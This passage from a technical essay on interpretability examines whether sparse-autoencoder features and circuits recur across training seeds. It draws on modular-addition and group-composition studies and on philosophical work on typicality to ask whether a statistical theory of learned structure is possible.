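They also built artificial activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features for the other 80 recurred almost perfectly, while those for the 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. Rotation within the plane probably cannot explain such a low rate by itself. If four directions are evenly spaced in a plane, every other direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them, close enough to count as a match. The learned features were probably bunched together or mixed with directions from outside the plane.

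### Why features fail to recur

Runs may learn different features because there are several equally good ways to divide a region. Training may also get stuck in different local optima, solutions that small adjustments cannot improve even though a better one exists. The recurring subspace does not distinguish between these explanations, because a dictionary that had mixed up the true features within a region would still span that region.

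When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. This plateau is consistent with both explanations, because more training would not make runs agree if several solutions were equally good or if the runs were stuck in local optima.

Artificial data with a single correct answer provide a better test. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, built activations in 768 dimensions by adding up about 60 random directions from a known dictionary. They then measured the average cosine between the true directions and those learned by TopK SAEs:

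| True features | Average cosine with the true directions |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 |

With 12,288 features, the result was barely above chance. Choi and colleagues' method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all their artificial settings, including this one, so the data contained enough information to recover them. Standard SAEs can therefore fail to reproduce features even when there is only one right answer.

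Their method replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse combination of the current directions for each activation. On real image and language models, it raised the average cosine between seeds to 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average for six types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. Better training therefore removes some of the disagreement between seeds on real activations, but a good deal remains.

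Song and colleagues use a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions and that no two such combinations give the same activation. Any two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. The required number of examples is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from a dictionary of F, which is more than 10^360 for k = 64 and F = 16,384. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the unique solution. It therefore shows that sparsity can in principle determine the features, but not that it will do so in a practical SAE.

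Feature splitting also complicates comparison, because a small dictionary may have one broad feature where a larger one has several narrow ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some added new information, while others could replace similar existing features. They also trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE and found that many features broke down into combinations of simpler ones. Neither dictionary size therefore gave a complete list of basic units.

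Peng and colleagues explain splitting with an example about pets. Suppose a model has separate directions for pets, dogs and cats, and "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is. A dictionary with room for one feature learns a broad "pet" feature. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three directions.

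This pattern appeared with words that start with "a". A dictionary of 512 features had a feature for the letter. In a dictionary of 2,048, that feature mostly stopped responding to words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", but in one of 131,072 it covered all of them again. The effect disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more active features.

Two seeds could yield different features if a family like this had more features in one run than in the other. But Paulo and Belrose doubt that a related problem, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, is the main cause of seed dependence. According to earlier work, that problem gets worse with longer training and better when more features can be active. Agreement between seeds, however, rises with longer training and falls when more features can be active.

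Rare features are also harder to reproduce. Song and colleagues grouped the features of TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M by how often they were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

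Features that are rarely active get few training updates, and a dictionary of limited size reduces its error more by representing common features. But rarity only partly explains why some features don't recur across runs. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unshared features that were active more often than features shared by all nine dictionaries.

Too many features can also cause runs to disagree. When Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on artificial data with only 80 true ones, the learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with those from another run. The extra features gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same thing. When the dictionary was much too small, with 80 features for 800 true ones, both figures were lower (0.75 and 0.60).

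No single explanation fits all of these results. Choi and colleagues' experiments give the clearest evidence for a cause, because they had a known correct answer and a method that found it. Nobody knows the correct answer for GPT-2's unstable features, but it would be useful to apply that method to the same GPT-2 activations and see whether the recurring subspace breaks up into recurring features.

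### Methods that make dictionaries agree

Training every dictionary from the same seed easily makes them agree. A method for stable dictionaries is therefore informative only if it produces agreement between runs that could otherwise have learned different dictionaries.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters of activations. Their dictionaries seemed more stable than ordinary ones, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that all the runs started from the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. Only the encoder weights and the order of the data varied between runs.

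Brzozowski and Chung then separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the shared start. In the table, 0 means identical dictionaries and larger numbers mean less agreement.

| Type of SAE and starting point | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

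An ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most stable. When archetypal dictionaries started from different random points instead, the distance between them fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while the distance between ordinary dictionaries fell to 0.17. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence in these tests. The tests were small, with images from a single category and one layer of one language model, so the constraint may help in other settings.

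Brzozowski and Chung recommend tracking the distance between dictionaries throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, the data are causing the runs to converge, but if it is zero from the start, the final agreement is little evidence of this.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the dot product of each feature's encoder row and decoder column to equal 1. In ordinary SAEs, this dot product is close to zero for many features, and these tend to be poor features that other runs do not find. The constraint improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B and also improved reconstruction. It removes some of the freedom that lets runs learn different features, but it does not fix the feature directions in advance as a shared start does.

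Another approach, described by Gerasimov and colleagues, is to use ordered dictionaries, which train progressively larger groups of features to reconstruct the activations, beginning with the first few. This gives each feature a place in the order and improves consistency, but the method partly imposes that order.

A method's own rules can produce perfect agreement across seeds that disappears when the data change. Principal component analysis (PCA) is an extreme example. Its directions must be perpendicular and ordered by how much the data vary along them, so it normally finds the same ones every time on the same data. But when Peng and colleagues compared PCA directions from different sets of texts, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. For SAE features, between 26% and 59% matched. Training on different text would be a useful check for any method said to stabilize dictionaries.

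Near-duplicate features can also inflate agreement between seeds. Choi and colleagues tested their method on an image model with and without its penalty for similar features. The average cosine between seeds was 0.85 without the penalty and 0.78 with it. But without the penalty, 5,564 of the 12,288 features were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full method. If a stable direction appears in the dictionary many times, the average counts it each time.

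Gerasimov and colleagues used recurrence to pool features across seeds. They collected the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, while a dictionary built from the least recurrent features did much worse.

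So the stable features already captured most of what the dictionary needed. But the further training made some of them less reproducible again, which suggests that the directions that vary between runs are also somewhat useful.

### Retraining the network as well

The comparisons between seeds above all used a fixed network. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, also trained dictionaries on a second Pythia-160M with a different seed. Two separately trained networks can represent the same feature in different directions, so they compared when features were active. For each feature of the first network, they took its highest correlation with any feature in any layer of the second, over a million tokens. They repeated this with Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention.

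| What differed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the dictionary's seed | 0.806 |
| The seeds of the network and the dictionary | 0.725 |
| The type of network | 0.681 |
| Random baseline | below 0.2 |

Retraining only the dictionary lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.806. Retraining the network as well lowered it by a further 0.081. By this rough measure, about 70% of the apparent difference between the two Pythia networks came from retraining the dictionary. Features may therefore recur across networks more reliably than a direct comparison of dictionaries suggests.

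The split is only approximate because correlations don't add the way variances do. A single pair of networks also can't show how much the result would vary with other seeds, and an average can't show which features recur in nearly every network.

Peng and colleagues compared two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Of the 131,072 features in each dictionary, about 11,000 (8%) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) with at least 0.5. The matches included features for mechanical bearings and comments in code. Two dictionaries this large would probably differ a great deal even if they were trained on the same network, so the low percentages don't measure how much the models themselves differ.

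Neither study tests self-averaging. A test would require several networks at each of several sizes, with at least two dictionaries for each network. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand how dictionary size should grow with network size, because that choice alone can raise or lower the share of features that recur.

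## Comparing circuits and learned algorithms

Two networks can have the same features and still compute with them differently, so a full comparison has to include their circuits. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits recur across models trained on similar tasks, an idea called the universality hypothesis. Their evidence came from image models, many of which have early-layer curve detectors built from similar connections.

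*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under weak universality, all runs follow the same general principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Under strong universality, the features and circuits are also the same across runs.

### One method, different matrices

Chughtai and colleagues tested both forms on tasks from group theory. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation from the set. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group. The network receives two reorderings, a and b, and has to output ab, the single reordering that has the same effect as the two combined.

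Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. Such an assignment is called a matrix representation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks use these matrices as follows:

1. Convert a and b to ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the two matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, then adding up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

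The simplest example is the "sign" representation, which assigns 1 to a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. Multiplying two signs gives the sign of the combined reordering, but this only narrows the answer from 120 possibilities to 60. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices and identifies the answer uniquely.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the unexplained part of the scores did not change the loss. Removing the standard representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random (4.79).

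*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) reports the same algorithm, based on group representations, in networks of two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. But the representations the networks used varied between seeds. Across 50 runs on composing permutations, most networks learned the sign and standard representations, some learned others, and the number of representations learned also varied. This is evidence for weak universality, where networks share a type of solution, and against strong universality, where they all learn the same features.

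The choice was only partly random, however. The networks consistently learned the sign representation early, and none of the 50 learned the representation with 6×6 matrices. They also learned the standard representation more often than a closely related one that would have performed better for the same total weight size. A researcher who wants to know what this training recipe produces therefore needs the probability of each representation, which can't be estimated from one network.

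Even the claim about the shared method is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm.

### Adding with a few frequencies

Addition modulo a prime number p is a simpler case. Modulo 13, numbers wrap around as on a clock with 13 hours, so 9 + 7 = 3. A network can do this by placing each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is called the frequency. At k = 1 the numbers go round in order, and at k = 5 each number is five places after the last. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the score for a possible answer c is

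cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is largest when c is the correct sum. Frequencies k and p − k give the same scores, so there are six distinct frequencies for p = 13.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours on the circle. Adding the scores from two frequencies works much better, because wrong answers that are close to the right one on one circle are further away on the other:

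| Distance of c from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| Score at k = 5 | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.33 | 0.14 | −1.33 |

The right answer's lead over the next best rises from 0.11 to 1.31. The pairs {2, 3} and {4, 6} have the same lead as {1, 5}, because multiplying both frequencies by the same number only changes which wrong answers get which scores. The other 12 pairs have smaller leads of 0.55 or 0.99, but these are still positive, so all 15 pairs solve the task.

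With larger numbers, there are far more sets to choose from. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies to add modulo n, the right answer leads by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 113, a single frequency gives a lead of 0.0015, while six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving a lead above 0.6. There are about 32 million ways to choose six of the 56 frequencies, and most of them give a lead that large. Making n ten times larger raises the required number only from six to eight. McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly as the logarithm of n.

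In principle a network can add with fewer frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that any choice of nonzero frequencies works if the network is wide enough and its neurons have random phases. Trained networks of ordinary size seem to need several. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), Ding, Guo and colleagues removed all but one of the circles a network had learned, and the network could no longer add. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

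### How the seed selects frequencies

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a single neuron ends up with one frequency. The neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all frequencies. Each frequency has a strength α in the incoming weights, a strength β in the outgoing weights, and a phase mismatch, which is zero when the outgoing wave has twice the phase of the incoming one.

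Their theory mainly covers neurons that square their input. The useful part of such a neuron's output at a given frequency is proportional to α²β. Gradient descent therefore increases β at a rate proportional to α², and α at a rate proportional to αβ, as long as the mismatch is small. Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the current strength, so a small early lead becomes much larger. For example, if x grows at the rate x², a frequency that starts at 1 grows a hundredfold in the time that one starting at 0.9 grows ninefold.

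He and colleagues proved that, with small starting weights, the frequency that combines high initial strength with low mismatch comes to dominate a neuron. The seed therefore determines each neuron's frequency, much as it determined which teacher unit each student unit copied. The proof covers early training, but their experiments with standard ReLU neurons produced the same single-frequency pattern.

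Since frequencies compete separately within each neuron, a wide layer can end up with every frequency. He et al. found all 11 frequencies for p = 23 in a layer of 512 neurons. If each neuron picked a frequency independently and with equal probability, each frequency would have about 47 neurons, give or take 7, and the chance of missing one would be negligible. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports a nearly even distribution in a layer of 1,024 neurons.

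Ding and colleagues studied networks that first convert each number to a learned list of values, called an embedding. In these networks, the frequencies compete across the whole network, and only three to five survive. For p = 59 there are 29 frequencies. If four survived in each run and each was equally likely to survive, a given frequency would appear in 14% of runs, with a relative variance of about 6. Two runs would share about half a frequency on average.

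To predict which frequencies would survive training, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the dataset. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embedding, the more often it survived (a correlation of 0.85). They then changed the strength of one frequency before training. It nearly always survived if they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely did if they made it much weaker, so starting strength is a cause of survival.

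They also trained a classifier to predict survival from each frequency's starting strength and its growth over the first few steps. It was right 83.8% of the time. But if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless they balanced the numbers of surviving and non-surviving frequencies.

The design of the network therefore determines which properties recur. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer was enough to make networks switch from learning all the frequencies to learning a few:

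| Property | Networks that keep a few frequencies | Wide networks that keep all |
|---|---|---|
| General method | Recurs | Recurs |
| Number of frequencies | Varies a little | Recurs |
| Which frequencies | Varies | Recurs |
| Frequency of a particular neuron | Varies | Varies |

The seed has this much influence because the task treats all frequencies alike. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) encoded the numbers as a sum of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the strongest frequencies first. Real data probably also favour some features over others, so features in language models may depend less on the seed than frequencies do in the symmetric task.

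### Clock and pizza

Networks that use the same frequencies can combine them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that start by placing a and b on a circle. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the point at the sum of their angles, then scores each answer with the cosine formula above.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead, which lies inside the circle. The direction of the midpoint gives half the combined angle, possibly reversed, and doubling that angle removes the ambiguity. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score as

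|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is small when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. For p = 13, a = 0 and b = 6, the signal has only 12% of its full strength at k = 1 but 57% at k = 5. Using several frequencies helps the pizza algorithm in a second way, because each frequency is weak for different pairs of numbers.

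The clock algorithm needs multiplication, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily. Small transformers with constant attention, which weights both numbers equally, learned the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also found both algorithms in a single network.

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron is active only when the answer is in a certain set of numbers, which are close together on that neuron's circle. Many neurons with different sets jointly identify the answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly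 proposes that the different networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

This kind of argument is risky because any network that adds correctly must narrow down the answer somehow, so a sufficiently vague description would fit every run. McCracken and colleagues' theory partly avoids this problem by making predictions that could have failed, such as the logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) adds some independent support by finding a small set of frequencies in a network that reads its inputs one at a time.

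But the extra factor in the pizza score is a real, measurable difference. Two runs can share the abstract algorithm and still make their weakest predictions on different inputs.

### Language models with different seeds

Nobody knows the complete algorithm of a language model, so researchers usually compare components that do simple, recognizable jobs, such as attention heads that attend to the previous token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports wide agreement that these heads form in many transformers, and argues that induction circuits are universal too.

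Attention heads are easier to compare between runs than directions in the residual stream. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) points out that attention patterns are tables with one row and one column per token, so researchers can compare two runs on the same text without fitting a rotation. They still have to match heads between runs, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

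Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* compares previous-token heads in nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott measured the average share of attention that a token gives to the one just before it. In each model, the highest share among the heads rose sharply around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variance. The layer in which the strongest head appeared varied more.

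Trott proposes that researchers specify how two components are "the same". They may match in what they do, when they develop, where they are in the network, which other components they work with, or how their weights are arranged. Previous-token heads, for example, matched well in timing but less well in position.

The larger models also developed these heads earlier and reached higher peaks. Some of this difference may come from taking the maximum over more heads. The study measured only where heads attend and did not disable them to test what they contribute.

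Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared whole models without matching heads. They trained a transformer with 16 attention heads and 3 million parameters from four seeds. For each head, they estimated how small changes to its weights affect the prediction of a particular token, relative to the overall loss. This gave 16 numbers, one per head, for every token in its context. A program then placed tokens with similar numbers close together on a two-dimensional map.

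During training, tokens that continue a repeated pattern moved away from the other tokens at about the time the induction circuit formed. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate "fin", which led the researchers to a previously unnoticed structure for counting them. The same kinds of token ended up in similar parts of the map in all four seeds.

This suggests that the runs organize their predictions in similar ways, but the seeds were compared mainly by eye, and reducing 16 dimensions to two distorts distances. Agreement in all four runs is also compatible with a true rate as low as 47%.

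Models that develop similarly can still behave differently at the end of training. Liao and Liang's 75 small models, for example, scored almost perfectly but applied different rules to conflicting facts. In 13 of the 25 training settings, the measure of which rule a model followed differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In eight settings, the seeds fell on opposite sides of the neutral value. Hardware randomness did not cause these differences, because repeating a run with the same seed gave an identical result.

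The step at which models learned to look up facts varied less between seeds and depended on the data. Models learned to do this before step 1,000 when the outdated value appeared 16 times in each document, and near step 6,000 when it appeared three times. Liao and Liang conclude that the training data determined when a mechanism appeared but not which one. As with the frequencies in modular addition, more than one solution solved the task equally well, and the seed determined which one a model learned.

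### Noise in the search

Liao and Liang inferred their models' rules from behaviour. Researchers who look for the circuit itself face an additional problem because the search can give different results on the same network.

A typical search tests every connection, or edge, between two components. It replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from an altered prompt, measures how much the output changes, and averages this effect over many prompts. It then keeps the edges with the largest effects. Exact measurements are slow, so most searches use faster approximations.

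Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit found by a search as an estimate from a sample. They drew 100 random resamples of the prompts, repeated the search on each and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 70 have an index of 70/130, or about 0.54.

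The circuits varied a great deal, both in GPT-2 small and in two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. Even exact measurements of an edge's effect differed widely between similar prompts, and the fast approximations added more noise. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of five times its mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of half the mean. Many edges will then cross the cut-off by chance. Rephrasing the prompts or changing the search settings also changed the circuits.

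Larger components are easier to identify consistently. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes a study of how two protein models, which predict sequences of amino acids, detect repeated segments. The researchers ran each search with five random seeds and counted the components that appeared in at least four of the five circuits:

| Model | Component | Found in any search | Found in at least four | Share |
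|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | Attention heads | 180 | 149 | 83% |
| ESM-3 | Neurons | 9,461 | 3,394 | 36% |
| ESM-C | Attention heads | 124 | 102 | 82% |
| ESM-C | Neurons | 19,233 | 3,510 | 18% |

As with dictionaries, running only one search on each of two networks would therefore exaggerate how much their neurons differ.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuits that five Pythia models use to copy a repeated sequence. They used common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others, and ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for common and rare tokens had noticeably different edges, as though the models had specialized.

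But circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the models have several redundant routes for the same information, and that small differences in the prompts can change which ones the search keeps.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Disabling components confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and their tests correctly found two mechanisms in all six.

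The method used to test a circuit can hide such differences. A common method keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In this study, doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Other tasks seem to involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other's variant, which is good evidence of different mechanisms.

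Edge overlap predicted poorly which pairs these were. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. The index was computed on the top 5% of edges, and two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.03. Even circuits that failed to transfer therefore shared many edges, and testing a circuit on new inputs was more informative than counting shared edges.

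### A procedure for comparing runs

1. **State the level of description.** "Both runs add by rotating around circles" and "both runs use frequencies 1 and 5" are different claims and need different evidence. So do claims about a head's behaviour, its layer and its connections. It is best to choose the level before looking at the results, because there is nearly always some level at which two runs agree.

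2. **Repeat the search on one network.** Use new samples of prompts and keep the components that appear consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, automate this by searching many random subsets of the prompts and classifying each component as included, excluded or undecided. If each subset leaves out about 90% of the prompts and a decision requires 95% agreement, their theorem guarantees with high confidence that adding, removing or replacing up to five prompts would not change it. Their circuits for language tasks had up to 80% fewer edges at the same or higher accuracy. The guarantee covers changes to the prompts, not to the network's seed.

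3. **Test whether the different circuits do the same job.** Run each circuit on the prompts used to find the others, keeping only its selected edges. If they all work, differences between their edges are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

4. **Compare networks.** Search each network at least twice, and match heads by what they do before counting shared edges. The agreement between searches on one network then provides a baseline. If two searches on the same network have a Jaccard index of 0.60 and searches on different networks have 0.55, most of the apparent difference between networks comes from the search. Agreement between seeds can in turn serve as the baseline for comparing training methods, as in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026).

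The networks should also be compared at the same stage of learning. In 32 of Liao and Liang's 75 runs, testing the model before and after it had learned to look up facts gave opposite answers about which rule it followed.

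## Judging whether recurring features allow a statistical theory

If many learned features recur from run to run, the methods that physicists use for gases and magnets might also work for the organized parts of a trained network. The argument has four steps:

1. Some features appear in nearly every run of a training recipe.
2. Those features are therefore typical of the ensemble of runs.
3. Statistical theory predicts what is typical of an ensemble.
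4. So statistical theory can predict organized structure, such as features and circuits.

This argument would reassure anyone who shares Weaver's worry that averages cannot handle coordinated parts. I don't think it works as it stands, but its conclusion may still be partly true.

### From typical features to typical networks

*Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics* (Frigg, 2009) defines typicality relative to a set, a property, and a measure that determines how much each part of the set counts. For networks, the set is all the runs that a training recipe can produce, and the property might be "has a feature for percent signs". The measure comes from the random number generator that draws the starting weights.

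A probability measure over starting states is easier to justify for networks than for gases. Physicists have to argue for theirs, and Goldstein writes in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* that it must be natural, meaning that people could have agreed on it before they considered the phenomenon. Programmers choose the distribution of a network's starting weights before training begins, so it meets this requirement.

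It is less clear how rare the exceptions must be. Crane and Wilhelm (2019) think in *The Logic of Typicality* that the standard varies with the context, and suggest that it might be one exception in 10^100 for gases and one in 10,000 for the behaviour of cells. Experiments on networks don't reach either standard. A dictionary feature that reappears in 95 out of 95 further runs could still be missing from 3% of all runs, and ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Physicists calculate their tiny probabilities instead of estimating them from observations. If each of N molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, the chance that all of them are in the left half is 1/2^N.

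Crane and Wilhelm also point out that two properties can each be typical even when having both is not. Suppose that 1,000 features each appear in 99% of runs, independently of one another. A run then lacks ten of them on average, and only about one run in 23,000 has them all, so a complete list of the typical features would describe almost no network.

The problem is milder for a small circuit. If it has five parts and each appears in 99% of runs, at least 95% of runs have all five. But the parts also have to be connected in the right way, which a list of features does not show.

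Most training runs may learn at least one of several features even when no single one of those features is typical. For example, nearly every network that learns modular addition uses some set of frequencies, though each particular frequency appears in only a minority of runs. A theory might therefore succeed in predicting the general kind of solution even though its details have no typical form to predict.

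### What "nearly every run has it" explains

If nearly every run of a training recipe produces a feature for percent signs, we can rule out an unusual seed as the reason a particular network has one, but we still don't know why the recipe produces that feature instead of another.

Philosophers of physics have had a similar dispute about gases. A gas released from one half of a box spreads through the whole box, and one explanation is that nearly all possible arrangements of the molecules are spread out. Frigg objects that a system does not move towards typical states just because they are typical. If the molecules never moved, or if they were oscillators that never affected one another, most arrangements would still be spread out. But the gas would not spread through the box, so an explanation also has to include the laws of motion.

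Goldstein and Nino Zanghì told Frigg that they had never meant to leave out the laws of motion. Goldstein says the gas will spread unless either the laws or its starting state is "ridiculously special". Frigg considers this version promising, but it needs a further claim about which laws are typical. Frigg and Werndl (2012) supply that claim in *Demystifying typicality*, arguing that typical laws for gases are "epsilon-ergodic", which roughly means that the system eventually explores all but a small fraction of its possible states.

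A theorist could make the same mistake with networks by showing that most weight settings that fit the training data have some property and concluding that training usually produces it. Training might rarely produce it, just as practical algorithms for the binary perceptron find solutions that are rare among all the correct ones. Retraining with new seeds avoids this mistake because every run includes the actual training process, but it shows only that the feature is typical. Explaining the feature by Goldstein's standard would require showing from the training rule and the data that nearly all starting weights lead to it. Reents and Urbanczik proved such a result for the overlaps in small student networks, but none exists for the features of a large language model.

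Not everyone accepts that typicality explains anything. Wilhelm (2019), in *Typical*, argues that facts about what is typical are explanatory in both physics and everyday life, and that typicality differs from probability. *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023) describes a continuing debate about how well such explanations succeed and how to define "almost all". The debate matters less for networks, because deriving which features are typical from the training process would be valuable whether or not philosophers called it an explanation.

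### Perfect agreement without a theory

A million copies of the same word processor all have the same menus, and the relative variance of any property of the program across copies is zero. But no statistical theory explains the position of the "print" command, because a programmer chose it and every computer received the same file.

Agreement between training runs supports a similarly limited conclusion. A trained network's properties depend on the seed and on everything the runs share, including the data, the architecture and the training rule. If a property is the same for every seed, then what the runs share must determine it. That narrows the search for a cause, but language model runs share an enormous amount of text, and the process by which that text produces the feature could be as complicated as the training run itself.

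A feature for percent signs appeared in both of the dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared most closely, presumably because percent signs are common and mark a distinctive kind of number. That explanation is reasonable, but giving a separate one for each of 32,768 features would produce a catalogue. A theory should derive many features from a few facts about the data.

Simon and colleagues argue that such theories should exist because, if many different systems behave alike, the behaviour should depend mainly on what the systems have in common. A description of that behaviour should then be simpler than a description of any one system. This argument is more convincing for very different systems than for runs of one recipe. Runs that differ only in their seeds have nearly everything in common, so almost any part of the recipe could explain why they agree.

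Their example of diffusion models is much more informative. These image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images when they start from the same noise. The details of the architecture therefore can't matter much, so the similarity must come from the data, the training objective and whatever general tendencies the architectures share. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have since made accurate quantitative predictions about such models by assuming a bias toward local structure and an ability to adapt to the geometry of images.

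### Typical for one recipe, rare for another

A feature can appear in every run of one recipe and in no run of another. If we pool equal numbers of runs from both, it appears in half of them. The small language models that turned statements into questions are a less extreme case. Changing their mixture of training sentences changed how many runs learned the correct rule.

Typicality across training recipes is harder to define, because there is no natural way to draw a recipe at random. For example, it is unclear whether a thousand slightly different learning rates should count as a thousand recipes. Frigg faces the same problem with laws of motion, since the space of possible laws has no obvious measure. He instead uses topology to define which sets of laws are negligibly small.

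*Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) considers which measures can define typical states, and requires anything typical to have probability one under every starting distribution of interest. This suggests a more practical approach for networks. Researchers could list the training recipes they care about and check whether a feature appears in nearly all runs of each. They would not have to decide how much weight to give each recipe, but they would still have to defend the list.

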